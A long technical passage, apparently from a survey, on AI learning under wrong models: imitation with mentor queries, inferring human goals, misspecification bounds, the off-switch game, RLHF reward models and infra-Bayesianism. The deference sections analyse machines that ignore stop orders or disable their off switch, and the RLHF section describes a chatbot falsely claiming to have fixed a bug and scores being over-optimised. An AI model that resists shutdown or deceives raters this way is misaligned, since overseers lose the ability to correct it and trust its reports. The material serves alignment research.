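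However, convergence can be extremely slow. When n numbers describe a situation, the bound on total extra risk shrinks roughly like T^(-1/(2n+1)) over T steps. With n = 10, this factor is still 0.52 after a million steps and reaches 0.01 only after 10⁴² steps.

The 2025 paper extends the approach to agents that earn rewards in environments with traps and infinitely many states. Plaut and colleagues prove that such an agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while its requests for help become rare. They say they need realizability because an agnostic online learner's extra mistakes can grow like √T, which is too fast for their proof to work.

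Suppose the agent asks the mentor whenever the nearest suitable answer is more than a distance r away. The mentor assumption then limits the added risk of each mistake to L·r, for some constant L. But r can't shrink faster than about T^(-1/n), or the agent would have to ask almost everywhere. The bound on total extra risk is therefore at least of order T^(1/2 − 1/n). With n = 10, the bound grows like T^0.4, but it needs to go to zero.

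The limit on how much each mistake can add to the risk of catastrophe doesn't depend on the policy class. If L is 1 and r is 0.001, a mistake adds at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the mentor's policy is outside the class. But in that case the imitator can keep making mistakes at a steady rate, and after 1,000 of them the bound on the total added risk reaches 100%.

A similarity check would have helped the furnace learner, whose class contained only thresholds. The nearest setting to 0.9 that the engineers had found safe was 0.58, so with r at 0.05 the learner would have asked for help instead of declaring 0.9 safe. But it would still have run the furnace at 0.62, which is unsafe but within 0.05 of 0.58. The assumption about similar situations fails here because the furnace's safety changes abruptly at 0.6.

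Plaut and colleagues discuss such jumps using spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rose sharply at a size of 3 mm, a good description of the situation would have to treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different. The agent doesn't need to construct that description, but it needs a measure of distance that reflects it. No measure of distance can help in the warning-light example, because the imitator's sensors don't record the light. The situation looks identical to thousands in which the demonstrator drove on, so the distance to the nearest of them is zero.

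## What can be learned about a person's goals from a wrong model of the person?

A system can imitate a person without modelling the person's goals, but it can't do much better than the person it imitates. Reward inference is the attempt to recover the goals behind a person's actions, so that a system can pursue them in new situations and by better means. In its best-known form, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a system observes a person's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns a number to everything the person might do or bring about.

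A system that infers a person's goals from their behaviour can be misspecified in two ways. Its class of rewards may leave out something the person cares about, as when a cleaning robot's rewards depend only on dust and speed but the person also wants quiet. Its model of choice, which connects rewards with behaviour, may also be wrong, and then the system can infer the wrong goals even if the true reward is in its class. Steinhardt and Evans point out that machine learning is good at predicting observable quantities but offers much less assurance about hidden ones. Goals are hidden, so a system can predict behaviour accurately and still be wrong about them.

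### Cake and fruit

Most work on reward inference uses the Boltzmann model of choice, also called noisy rationality. It assumes that a person in situation s takes action a with a probability proportional to

exp(β · Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after that action if they act as well as possible from then on. The number β measures consistency. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best action. With two options and β = 1, the log-odds of choosing one over the other equal the difference in their values.

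Suppose a person picks cake over fruit three times out of four. A learner that assumes the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in value infers that cake is worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more to the person than fruit. But if temptation adds 2 to the pull of cake at the moment of choice, without making cake any better for the person, the true difference is 1.1 − 2 = −0.9, so fruit is worth about 0.9 more.

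More data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong sign. Its 95% interval for cake's advantage runs from about 0.65 to 1.55 after 100 choices, and from 1.05 to 1.14 after 10,000.

The learner's forecasts are perfect here, whereas the earlier examples of confident convergence to a false hypothesis produced bad forecasts. The learner expects the person to pick cake 75% of the time, and they do. But if the learner then stocks the kitchen with only cake, the person loses 0.9 per meal compared with eating fruit. Left to choose, they would lose only 0.68 per meal on average, because they sometimes pick fruit.

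### Can behaviour separate goals from biases?

A designer could add temptation to the model as a second unknown, but only the sum of the two unknowns affects behaviour. The person could value cake 1.1 more than fruit and feel no temptation, or value fruit 10 more than cake and feel a temptation of 11.1. The designer could not tell which is true from any number of observed meals.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, for example one that ignores the reward and always outputs the same behaviour. They assume that the system already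 knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

Statisticians usually break such ties by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any. For a person who always eats cake, these are:

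- The person wants nothing, and their planner always outputs "eat cake".
- The person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they pursue it perfectly.
- The person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

These explanations are short because any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can generate it, and a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into one of the three. Each is therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest planner and reward that fit. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so a sensible account of someone's values has an alternative of similar length with exactly the opposite values. If the two programs differ by 10 bits, a prior that halves with every extra bit favours the shorter one by about 1,000 to 1, and no data will change that ratio.

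Realizability doesn't solve this problem. Even if the true planner and reward are in the class with positive prior weight w, the ln(1/w) bound limits only errors in predicting what the person will do, not errors about what the person wants.

The argument still relies on a conjecture by Armstrong and Mindermann that any reasonable account of a person is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify many odd details of human bias. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds about it.

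One reply is that the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might work by computing what the person wants and how they plan. The reasonable account would then be the simplest, and the absurd ones would be a few bits longer because they have to be built from it. Simplicity would favour the right answer, but only by a fixed factor. But the shortest program might instead simulate a brain without containing anything that resembles a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also concede that program lengths depend on the programming language, and that someone could contrive a language in which the true account is a single symbol.

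People infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. In the cake example, one might assume that what a person orders a week ahead, with no cake in sight, shows what they really want. If the person orders cake 29% of the time when ordering ahead, the learner can work out that fruit is worth 0.9 more than cake and that temptation adds 2. But the orders don't show that the person is more sincere when planning ahead, so someone has to supply that assumption.

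A learner that knows a person's type of irrationality can learn more about their goals than it could by observing a rational person. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know this type with learners that always use the Boltzmann model. Using the wrong model impaired learning far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice another one. The Boltzmann learner assumes they saw both and infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the other.

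Even a rational person's choice can leave their goal uncertain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling" that appears when every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. Suppose a traveller takes the train. If they want the cheapest trip, only the train is best, but if they want to arrive by noon, the train and a taxi are equally good. A learner that starts with even odds on the two goals can't give the first a probability above 2/3 after seeing this choice, however rational the traveller is.

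### Which mistakes are harmless?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters which errors a learner can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) answer this question for a learner that has unlimited data and finds a reward under which its model reproduces the person's behaviour exactly.

Suppose the learner uses the Boltzmann model and only needs a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that it succeeds if, in every situation, the person takes the best actions more often than any others and takes every action at least sometimes. The person can otherwise deviate from the model in any way. If temptation added only 0.5 to the pull of cake, the person would choose fruit 60% of the time. The learner would infer that fruit is worth 0.4 more than cake, which understates the difference but ranks them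 correctly. If temptation added more than 0.9, the person would choose cake more often, and the learner would wrongly rank it above fruit.

A learner that has to weigh goals against each other needs the whole ranking of policies, not just the best ones. Suppose the walk to fetch fruit lowers the person's reward by 0.6. The walk is worthwhile if the person values fruit 0.9 more than cake, but a learner that estimates the difference at 0.4 will advise against it. Skalse and Abate show that when the learner needs the whole ranking, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong value of β, which scales all rewards by the same factor. A model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error, even if the learner needs only the best policies.

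None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, or a wrong account of what the person's actions lead to. The 2022 paper suggested that small errors of this kind would presumably leave the ranking of policies roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that this is false in the worst case. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Two unrelated rewards are usually about 0.5 apart. If the class contains all reward functions, any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

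An example with two prizes shows how a small error in the model can reverse a conclusion. A person can take a prize worth 100 today or one worth 101.5 tomorrow, and a day's delay should reduce a reward's value by 1%. Tomorrow's prize is then worth 100.485 today, so the person should wait. But the person is slightly impatient and acts as if the reduction were 2%, which makes tomorrow's prize worth 99.47, so they take today's prize 63% of the time. A learner that knows the value of today's prize and assumes the person applies a 1% reduction infers from these choices that tomorrow's prize is worth only 100.5 before the reduction, and wrongly concludes that the person is better off not waiting.

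The learner's estimate is off by only 1%, but the right choice depends on a difference of half a percent. If both prizes were about ten times as large and the gap between their present values stayed the same, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the discount would reverse the conclusion.

Small errors in recording behaviour can have the same effect. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 picks cake over fruit 50.25% of the time if cake is worth 0.01 more, and 49.75% of the time if fruit is worth 0.01 more. These opposite rankings produce behaviour that differs by half a percentage point. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with rewards has this weakness.

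A difference of 0.01 can matter, because the unit depends on how consistently the person chooses. Someone who picks almost at random between two pension plans will seem to value them equally, even if one would give them a much better retirement.

These are worst-case results over all reward functions. Skalse and Abate note that a smaller class of rewards might exclude the bad cases, but the designer would then have to ensure the class still contains the true reward.

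### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether better models of people lead to better inferences about rewards. They begin with a negative result for problems with continuous actions. For any set of recorded actions, they construct a person about whom the learner's inference is badly wrong, even though the person's behaviour is as close to the learner's model as one likes in every situation and for every reward. The example is contrived, because the person deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions.

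Hong and colleagues then rule out such cases with two conditions. The data must single out one reward, and the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards, at a rate of at least some constant c, as the reward's parameters change. Under these conditions,

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) · model error,

where the model error is the average KL divergence from the person's behaviour to the model's predictions, given the true reward. If c is 0.2 and the model error is 0.001 nats, the inferred parameters are typically within about 0.1 of the true ones. The cake example doesn't contradict this bound. Its model error is 0.45 nats, which leaves room for the learner's error of 2.

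They tested the idea in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The simulated players were impatient, had false beliefs about the physics, or were still learning. The researchers also recorded ten real people and fitted a policy to their play. As the learner's model moved towards that policy, the learner's error about the reward fell steadily. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number in each experiment, such as the position of the landing pad, and an inferred reward with many unknowns can be wrong in many more ways.

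Hong and colleagues prove that the model error grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, while Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor can ruin the inference. Both results are correct, though they seem to contradict each other, because the two groups answer different questions.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Distance between the rewards' parameters | Difference in how the rewards rank policies |
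| Rewards covered | One true reward that the data identify | The worst case over all rewards |
| Main condition | Log-probabilities curve downwards at a rate of at least c | Behaviour doesn't change when rewards change in ways that cancel out over time |

In the example with two prizes, an error of one percentage point in the discount caused a 1% error in the prize's value, in line with the first result. It also reversed the ranking, as the second result allows. The constants in the first result can also be large. With two actions, rewards of up to 100 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, its limit on the model error is 20,000 nats, which is far too high to be useful.

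The ranking matters more for a safety guarantee, because a system that optimises an inferred reward acts on the ranking. Hong and colleagues admit that even a simple navigation problem can violate their curvature condition. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could get catastrophically bad inferences "without knowing it".

### Why an uncertain machine accepts correction

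Some researchers hope that a machine that is unsure about human goals will let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch the machine off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching the machine off is worth 0. The machine tries to maximize the value to the person but is unsure of U.

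Suppose it believes that U is 10 with probability 80% and −20 with probability 20%. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the person knows U and chooses rationally, they will allow the action only when U is 10, so asking is worth 8 on average. In general, asking such a person is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, which is never less than the value of acting or switching off.

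Asking can still be best if the person makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly 10% of the time, asking is worth 6.8, which is more than 4. But if the machine is certain that U is 10, its expected value is 10 from acting and only 9 from asking, so it does better by its own estimate if it disables the switch. This can be reasonable. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

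*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that, under several models of imperfect rationality, a machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. An uncertain machine may still have reasons not to ask. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code works with. Although the person is rational, under the best plan for the pair the assistant sometimes runs the code without asking.

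### How a wrong class ends deference

The case for deference depends on what the machine thinks it could learn from an order to stop. If its class of rewards is wrong, the argument fails in these steps:

1. The machine lets a person overrule it because an order to stop could be evidence that U is negative.
2. By Bayes' rule, the order can shift weight only towards rewards that already have some.
3. If U is positive under every reward with positive weight, it stays positive on average after any order.
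4. The machine can therefore explain an order to stop only as a mistake.
5. Since it expects to lose something whenever a person stops it by mistake, it prefers to act without asking.

Suppose the class contains only U = 5 and U = 10, with equal weights, but the true value is −20. If the machine's model assumes people choose wrongly 10% of the time, the expected value is 7.5 for acting and 6.75 for asking, so the machine acts. If the person then orders it to stop, that order has a probability of 10% under both hypotheses, so the weights don't change. The machine carries on, and the person loses 20.

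This machine is uncertain about U, so uncertainty alone isn't enough to make a machine defer. Some of that uncertainty has to be about whether the action is harmful.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot that maximises an inferred reward follows an order only if the order is optimal under at least one reward in its class. In their example, a reward is a weighted sum of two features, and the three possible actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, the middle action's value lies between the other two, so it is never the single best. If the actions are reversing, stopping and driving forward, the robot never obeys an order to stop, except perhaps when all three actions tie. Adding a third feature that records whether the robot is moving would fix this.

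In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less often than they would have with the right features, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often and still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that a designer should prefer too many features to too few. They also show that a wrong value for the person's consistency doesn't change the actions of a robot that uses the best-fitting reward, but can change the actions of one that averages over the posterior.

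*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows the effect a single programming error can have in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In the paper's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, but the machine assigns each value a probability of 50%. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the machine values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

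A machine with the error expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person says. With probability 5%, the machine has the error and θ is 1, and the result is worth −50 to the person. This contributes −2.5 to the average, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game has a negative expected value whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey it, because shutting down is worth 0 and the machine expects at least 2 from continuing.

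A wrong prior can do the same damage without any sign error. If the machine gives θ = 1 a probability of zero, it will value the risky action at 2 no matter how many times it is ordered to stop. A very small probability is only a little better. Suppose the machine gives θ = 1 a probability of one in ten million and treats an order to stop as 99 times as likely when θ is 1. One order raises the probability to about one in 100,000, and the machine would need three independent orders before it preferred to shut down.

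The earlier theorems about deference assume that the machine has the correct posterior, so they don't cover these machines. Carey argues for systems that shut down under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. If the machine is hard-coded to obey the shutdown order, the person can achieve an average value of 0.9 in Carey's example. But if a faulty machine can avoid the states in which the shutdown button works, it has a reason to do so, and the expected value is negative again.

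*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if some human values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the true utility function that the machine is trying to learn doesn't exist. Suppose someone can't rank a career in music against one in medicine, even if the music career paid slightly more. A learner that scores every option with one number could rate the two careers as equal, but it would then have to prefer music once the salary rose. A larger class of reward functions of this kind wouldn't help, because each function would still rank one career above the other or rate them exactly equal.

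### Language models trained on preferences

Companies often train chatbots on human comparisons between pairs of answers. They first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. They usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model for two options. In this model, the log-odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B equal A's score minus B's.

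This model can fail in the same way as the one in the cake example. Suppose a chatbot falsely claims to have fixed a bug, and a rival answer admits that the bug is still there. Raters who see the messages but not the code might prefer the false claim three times out of four. The false claim then scores 1.1 higher, even if every rater would have chosen the honest answer after checking the code. Hiring more raters with the same limited view makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

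The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one set of scores describes all raters. Suppose 90% of people find answer A 1 unit more helpful than B, but A harms the other 10% by 100 units. A is then worse by 9.1 units on average. If each rater picks the answer that is better for them, the fitted model still scores A 2.2 higher than B, because the comparisons record how many people prefer A but not by how much.

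Sometimes no Bradley–Terry scores fit the raters' preferences. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

A reward model can also be accurate on average and still lead to terrible results once a chatbot optimises its scores. Suppose the scores are exactly right for all but one in 10,000 of the chatbot's original answers, and the true values of these answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The remaining kind of answer is worth −100 but scores 2. The average error is only about 0.01. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, equal to some weight times the KL divergence.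 The best policy under each weight can be calculated exactly:

| Penalty weight | Share of harmful answers | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.17% | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 7% | 0.89 | −6.2 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 1.95 | −96 |

The average score rises throughout, so someone who watched only the scores would see steady progress.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI systems are exposed to failures of this kind. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. A trained model would miss even a perfect objective because of limits in its hypothesis class, data and optimisation, and in practice the objective is itself an imperfect version of what the developers want. Maier and colleagues say that nobody can predict how much a system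 can be optimised before its results go against the developers' intentions, and they call for a limit on optimisation.

The argument supports caution, but it doesn't establish that any particular system will reach that point. The collapse in the example depends entirely on one overrated kind of answer. At a penalty weight of 0.2, this kind of answer appears in about one sample in 14, so raters who could recognise it could correct the scores before anyone lowered the weight further. If they couldn't recognise it, they would keep scoring it highly.

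## How does infra-Bayesianism weaken the assumption?

A hypothesis that gives a probability to everything the learner might observe is false if even one of those probabilities is wrong. Theory B in the guardrail example had the right risk of harm, but it lost nearly all its weight because it was wrong about a routine signal. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel developed for misspecified classes, allows a hypothesis to describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Such a hypothesis is true as long as the part it describes is correct.

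In an example Kosoy gives on AXRP, the world is an infinite sequence of bits, and one hypothesis is that every bit in an even position is 0. This hypothesis doesn't constrain the odd positions, which might follow a pattern that no program can compute. A Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the odd bits as well, and averaging over many possibilities doesn't avoid this, because an average of distributions is itself a single distribution. A Bayesian who puts the chance of a 1 at 50% will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next odd bit is 1. Someone who knows the pattern can then sell them tickets only when the bit will be 0. A learner that plans for the worst case the partial hypothesis allows would pay nothing for that ticket, but would pay up to $1 for one that pays $1 if an even bit is 0.

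An infra-Bayesian learner has many partial hypotheses and can give each a prior weight. It still needs at least one of them to be true, which is a much weaker form of realizability.

### Credal sets and the worst case

The hypothesis about even bits corresponds to the set of all probability distributions under which those bits are certain to be 0. In general, a hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its boundary. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) points out that adding missing mixtures and boundary points to a set never changes a worst case, so these requirements lose no generality.

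The worst-case expectation of a reward f over a credal set Ψ is

E_Ψ[f] = the minimum of E_μ[f] over all distributions μ in Ψ.

The agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected reward across the distributions in the set. This reward is the maximin value, the most the agent can guarantee in expectation without knowing which distribution is right.

Kosoy illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People usually value a $100 bet on red more if the ball comes from the first urn, and likewise for black. No prior explains both preferences, because under any prior the red and black bets on the second urn are worth $100 together, just as they are on the first. A credal set does explain them. If the probability of red from the second urn can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, each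 bet on that urn is worth $40 in the worst case, while each bet on the first is worth $50.

Someone who holds both bets on the second urn is certain to receive $100, which is more than the $80 the bets are worth separately. Under a single probability distribution, the value of the two bets together would equal the sum of their separate values. Randomising can help for the same reason. An agent that tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on wins with probability one half whatever the second urn contains, so it secures an expected payoff of $50 instead of $40.

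These ideas are older than infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Pathak credit Isaac Levi with the term "credal set" and Peter Walley with a general theory of imprecise probability built around such sets, published in 1991. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule of maximising worst-case expected utility from natural axioms about preferences. Kosoy says on AXRP that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is applying imprecise probability to reinforcement learning.

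### A bandit with unknown odds

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) applies the maximin rule to a bandit with two actions, or arms. Each pull of an arm gives a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of getting 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. An unknown, possibly hostile process picks new probabilities within these ranges before every pull.

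The maximin rule picks arm 2, which guarantees an average of 0.4 per pull, or 400 over 1,000 pulls. Arm 1 guarantees only 300. A Bayesian agent can't act on the ranges alone, because it needs a precise prior. A uniform prior also leads to arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. But a prior concentrated on 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 leads to arm 1, which might average only 0.3.

The infra-Bayesian agent keeps choosing arm 2 even if arm 1 has done well, because nothing in its hypothesis connects past odds with future ones. If the probabilities happened to be 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 in every round, it would earn 0.3 less per pull, on average, than if it chose arm 1. To learn that arm 1 is better, it needs a second, stronger hypothesis.

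Suppose the class also contains a second hypothesis, under which arm 1 always pays with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, so it guarantees an average of at least 0.6 per pull. The range for arm 2 is the same as before. A simple learner could start with arm 1 and switch permanently to arm 2 if the average reward falls clearly below 0.6. If arm 1 actually pays with probability 0.3, the learner needs about 26 pulls to reject the second hypothesis with 99% confidence, though it needs a somewhat stricter test if it checks after every pull. Over those 26 pulls, it earns about 2.6 less than the 0.4 per pull that arm 2 guarantees.

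A hostile process could instead keep arm 1 at 0.6 for 1,000 pulls and then lower it to 0.3. The learner would switch only after about 170 more pulls, when its running average had fallen far enough. But by then it would have earned about 650, more than the roughly 470 that the original hypothesis guaranteed.

If the agent gives the two hypotheses equal prior weight, it averages their worst cases. Arm 1 is then worth 0.45 and arm 2 is worth 0.4, so the agent starts with arm 1. If it instead merges them into one credal set, arm 1 is worth only 0.3 and the agent chooses arm 2. The designer therefore has to decide which uncertainty to describe with prior weights and which to handle by having the agent assume the worst case. The second kind is often called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

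### How updating can undo a plan

Bayes' rule updates one distribution, and the obvious way to update a credal set is to apply the rule to each of its members. Appel and Kosoy published their theory in 2020 under their forum names, and Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, show why this fails. An agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It could be in either of two environments and has no probabilities for them:

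- In COPY, the reward is 1 if the agent's word matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't.
- In REVERSE HEADS, the reward is always 0.5 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0.

Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent doesn't randomise, that leaves two plans to compare before the toss:

| Plan | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
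|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent therefore plans to say "tails" whatever happens. Heads has probability one half in both environments, so if the coin lands heads, updating each environment separately leaves both in the set. Saying "heads" then earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

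A small change to the rewards would make the agent actively abandon the plan. Suppose saying "heads" after heads earned 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0. Always saying "tails" would still be the better plan, with a worst case of 0.5 compared with 0.3. But after seeing heads, the agent would prefer to say "heads", which now has a worst case of 0.1 instead of 0.

Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. The plan hedges across the two outcomes of the toss. Saying "tails" after tails earns enough in COPY that the agent can protect itself against REVERSE HEADS after heads. Once the coin lands heads, the separate update discards everything about tails, including the reason for the hedge.

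### Keeping track of what didn't happen

The infra-Bayesian update solves this by storing two numbers with each probability measure μ, a scale λ and a constant offset b. Together they value a reward f at

λ · E_μ[f] + b.

Before any observation, λ is 1 and b is 0. When the agent makes an observation, it updates μ by Bayes' rule and multiplies λ by the probability μ gave to the observation. It then adds to b the expected reward from the branches that the observation ruled out, weighted by the old λ and the probability of those branches.

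In the coin example, a result of heads multiplies both scales by 0.5. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have said "tails" and earned 1 in COPY or 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Tails had a probability of one half in both, so the offsets are 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS.

| After heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
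| Say "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

These are the same values as before the toss, so the agent follows its plan. The last step of the full update rescales the values so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. Here, it subtracts 0.25 from every value and divides the result by 0.5, which doesn't change how the options rank.

The offsets depend on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed tails. If it had mistakenly committed to saying "heads" in that case, the offsets would be 0 and 0.25, and saying "heads" would now be better, with a worst case of 0.25 instead of 0. The agent therefore still has to work out the value of branches that never happened. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) notes that the update doesn't solve this problem.

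The scale fixes another fault that adamShimi describes. Updating each distribution separately leaves out how well it predicted the observation. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if a machine is overheating and 0.01 if it isn't, and the agent has no prior probability for whether the machine is overheating. After an alarm, shutting down earns 1 if the machine is overheating and 0 if it isn't, and carrying on earns the reverse. If there is no alarm, the reward is 0.5 in either case.

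After an alarm, updating each hypothesis separately gives both actions a worst case of 0. The infra-Bayesian update gives the overheating hypothesis a scale of 0.9 and an offset of 0.05, and the other hypothesis a scale of 0.01 and an offset of 0.495. Shutting down then has a worst case of 0.495, compared with 0.05 for carrying on, so the alarm counts as strong evidence of overheating even without a prior.

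If the set contains only one distribution, all actions share the same scale and offset, so the agent ranks them as a Bayesian would. Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian program on four ordinary bandits, and it matched a Bayesian agent exactly. The program can handle some infinite sets by storing only their corners, because the update never creates new corners.

### A world that predicts the agent

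Leaving part of the world unspecified also helps when the environment contains something that can predict the agent. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one. In Aryal and colleagues' version, the transparent box holds $1. The opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise.

Suppose the agent's hypothesis doesn't specify the prediction. Taking only the opaque box is worth $0 in the worst case and taking both is worth $1, so the agent takes both and gets $1 if the predictor is accurate. On AXRP, Kosoy describes how to avoid this outcome by adding to the hypothesis that a false prediction leads to infinite reward. Infinite reward is never the worst case, so only correct predictions affect the worst case. Taking only the opaque box is then worth $10 and taking both is worth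 $1.

This addition never conflicts with what the agent sees, as long as the predictor is always right. Kosoy and Appel later replaced it with an empty credal set, which represents an event that the hypothesis rules out. The method doesn't work if the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero.

### Regret against what a model guarantees

A safety guarantee also needs a limit on how much the agent loses while it learns which hypothesis is true. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) derives such limits for a broad class of problems. A robust model M maps each action a to a credal set M(a) of probability distributions over observations. The model is true if, after every history, the distribution of the next observation lies in the set for the chosen action. The distribution can change over time within these sets and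 depend on everything the agent has done.

Write V_M for the model's maximin value, the highest expected reward per round that any action guarantees if M is true. Over T rounds, the agent's regret against M is

T · V_M − (expected total reward),

in the worst environment that M allows.

Several models can be true at once. If arm 1 of the bandit always pays with probability 0.65 and arm 2 with probability 0.5, both of the hypotheses above are true. The higher of their two guarantees is 0.6, so an agent with low regret against both must earn an average of at least nearly 0.6. More generally, an agent with low regret against every model in the class does at least about as well as the highest guarantee among the true models.

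Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the maximin value, a less demanding standard than the usual one, the best action in hindsight. They do this because, for some problems with several steps per episode, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### Earning and learning

An agent can keep its regret low if every choice either earns about what the models guarantee or helps to tell the models apart. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how well this is possible. Dylan Foster and co-authors introduced it for ordinary models, and Appel and Kosoy extended it to robust ones. In one of their versions, it is

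min over p, max over M of: V_M − E_p[f(a)] − γ · E_p[D²(a, M)].

Here p is the agent's probability distribution over actions, and f(a) is the reward it currently forecasts for action a. D²(a, M) is the squared Hellinger distance between its forecast for that action and the nearest distribution in M's credal set, so it is zero if the forecast lies anywhere in that set. The number γ sets how much reward the agent will give up for information.

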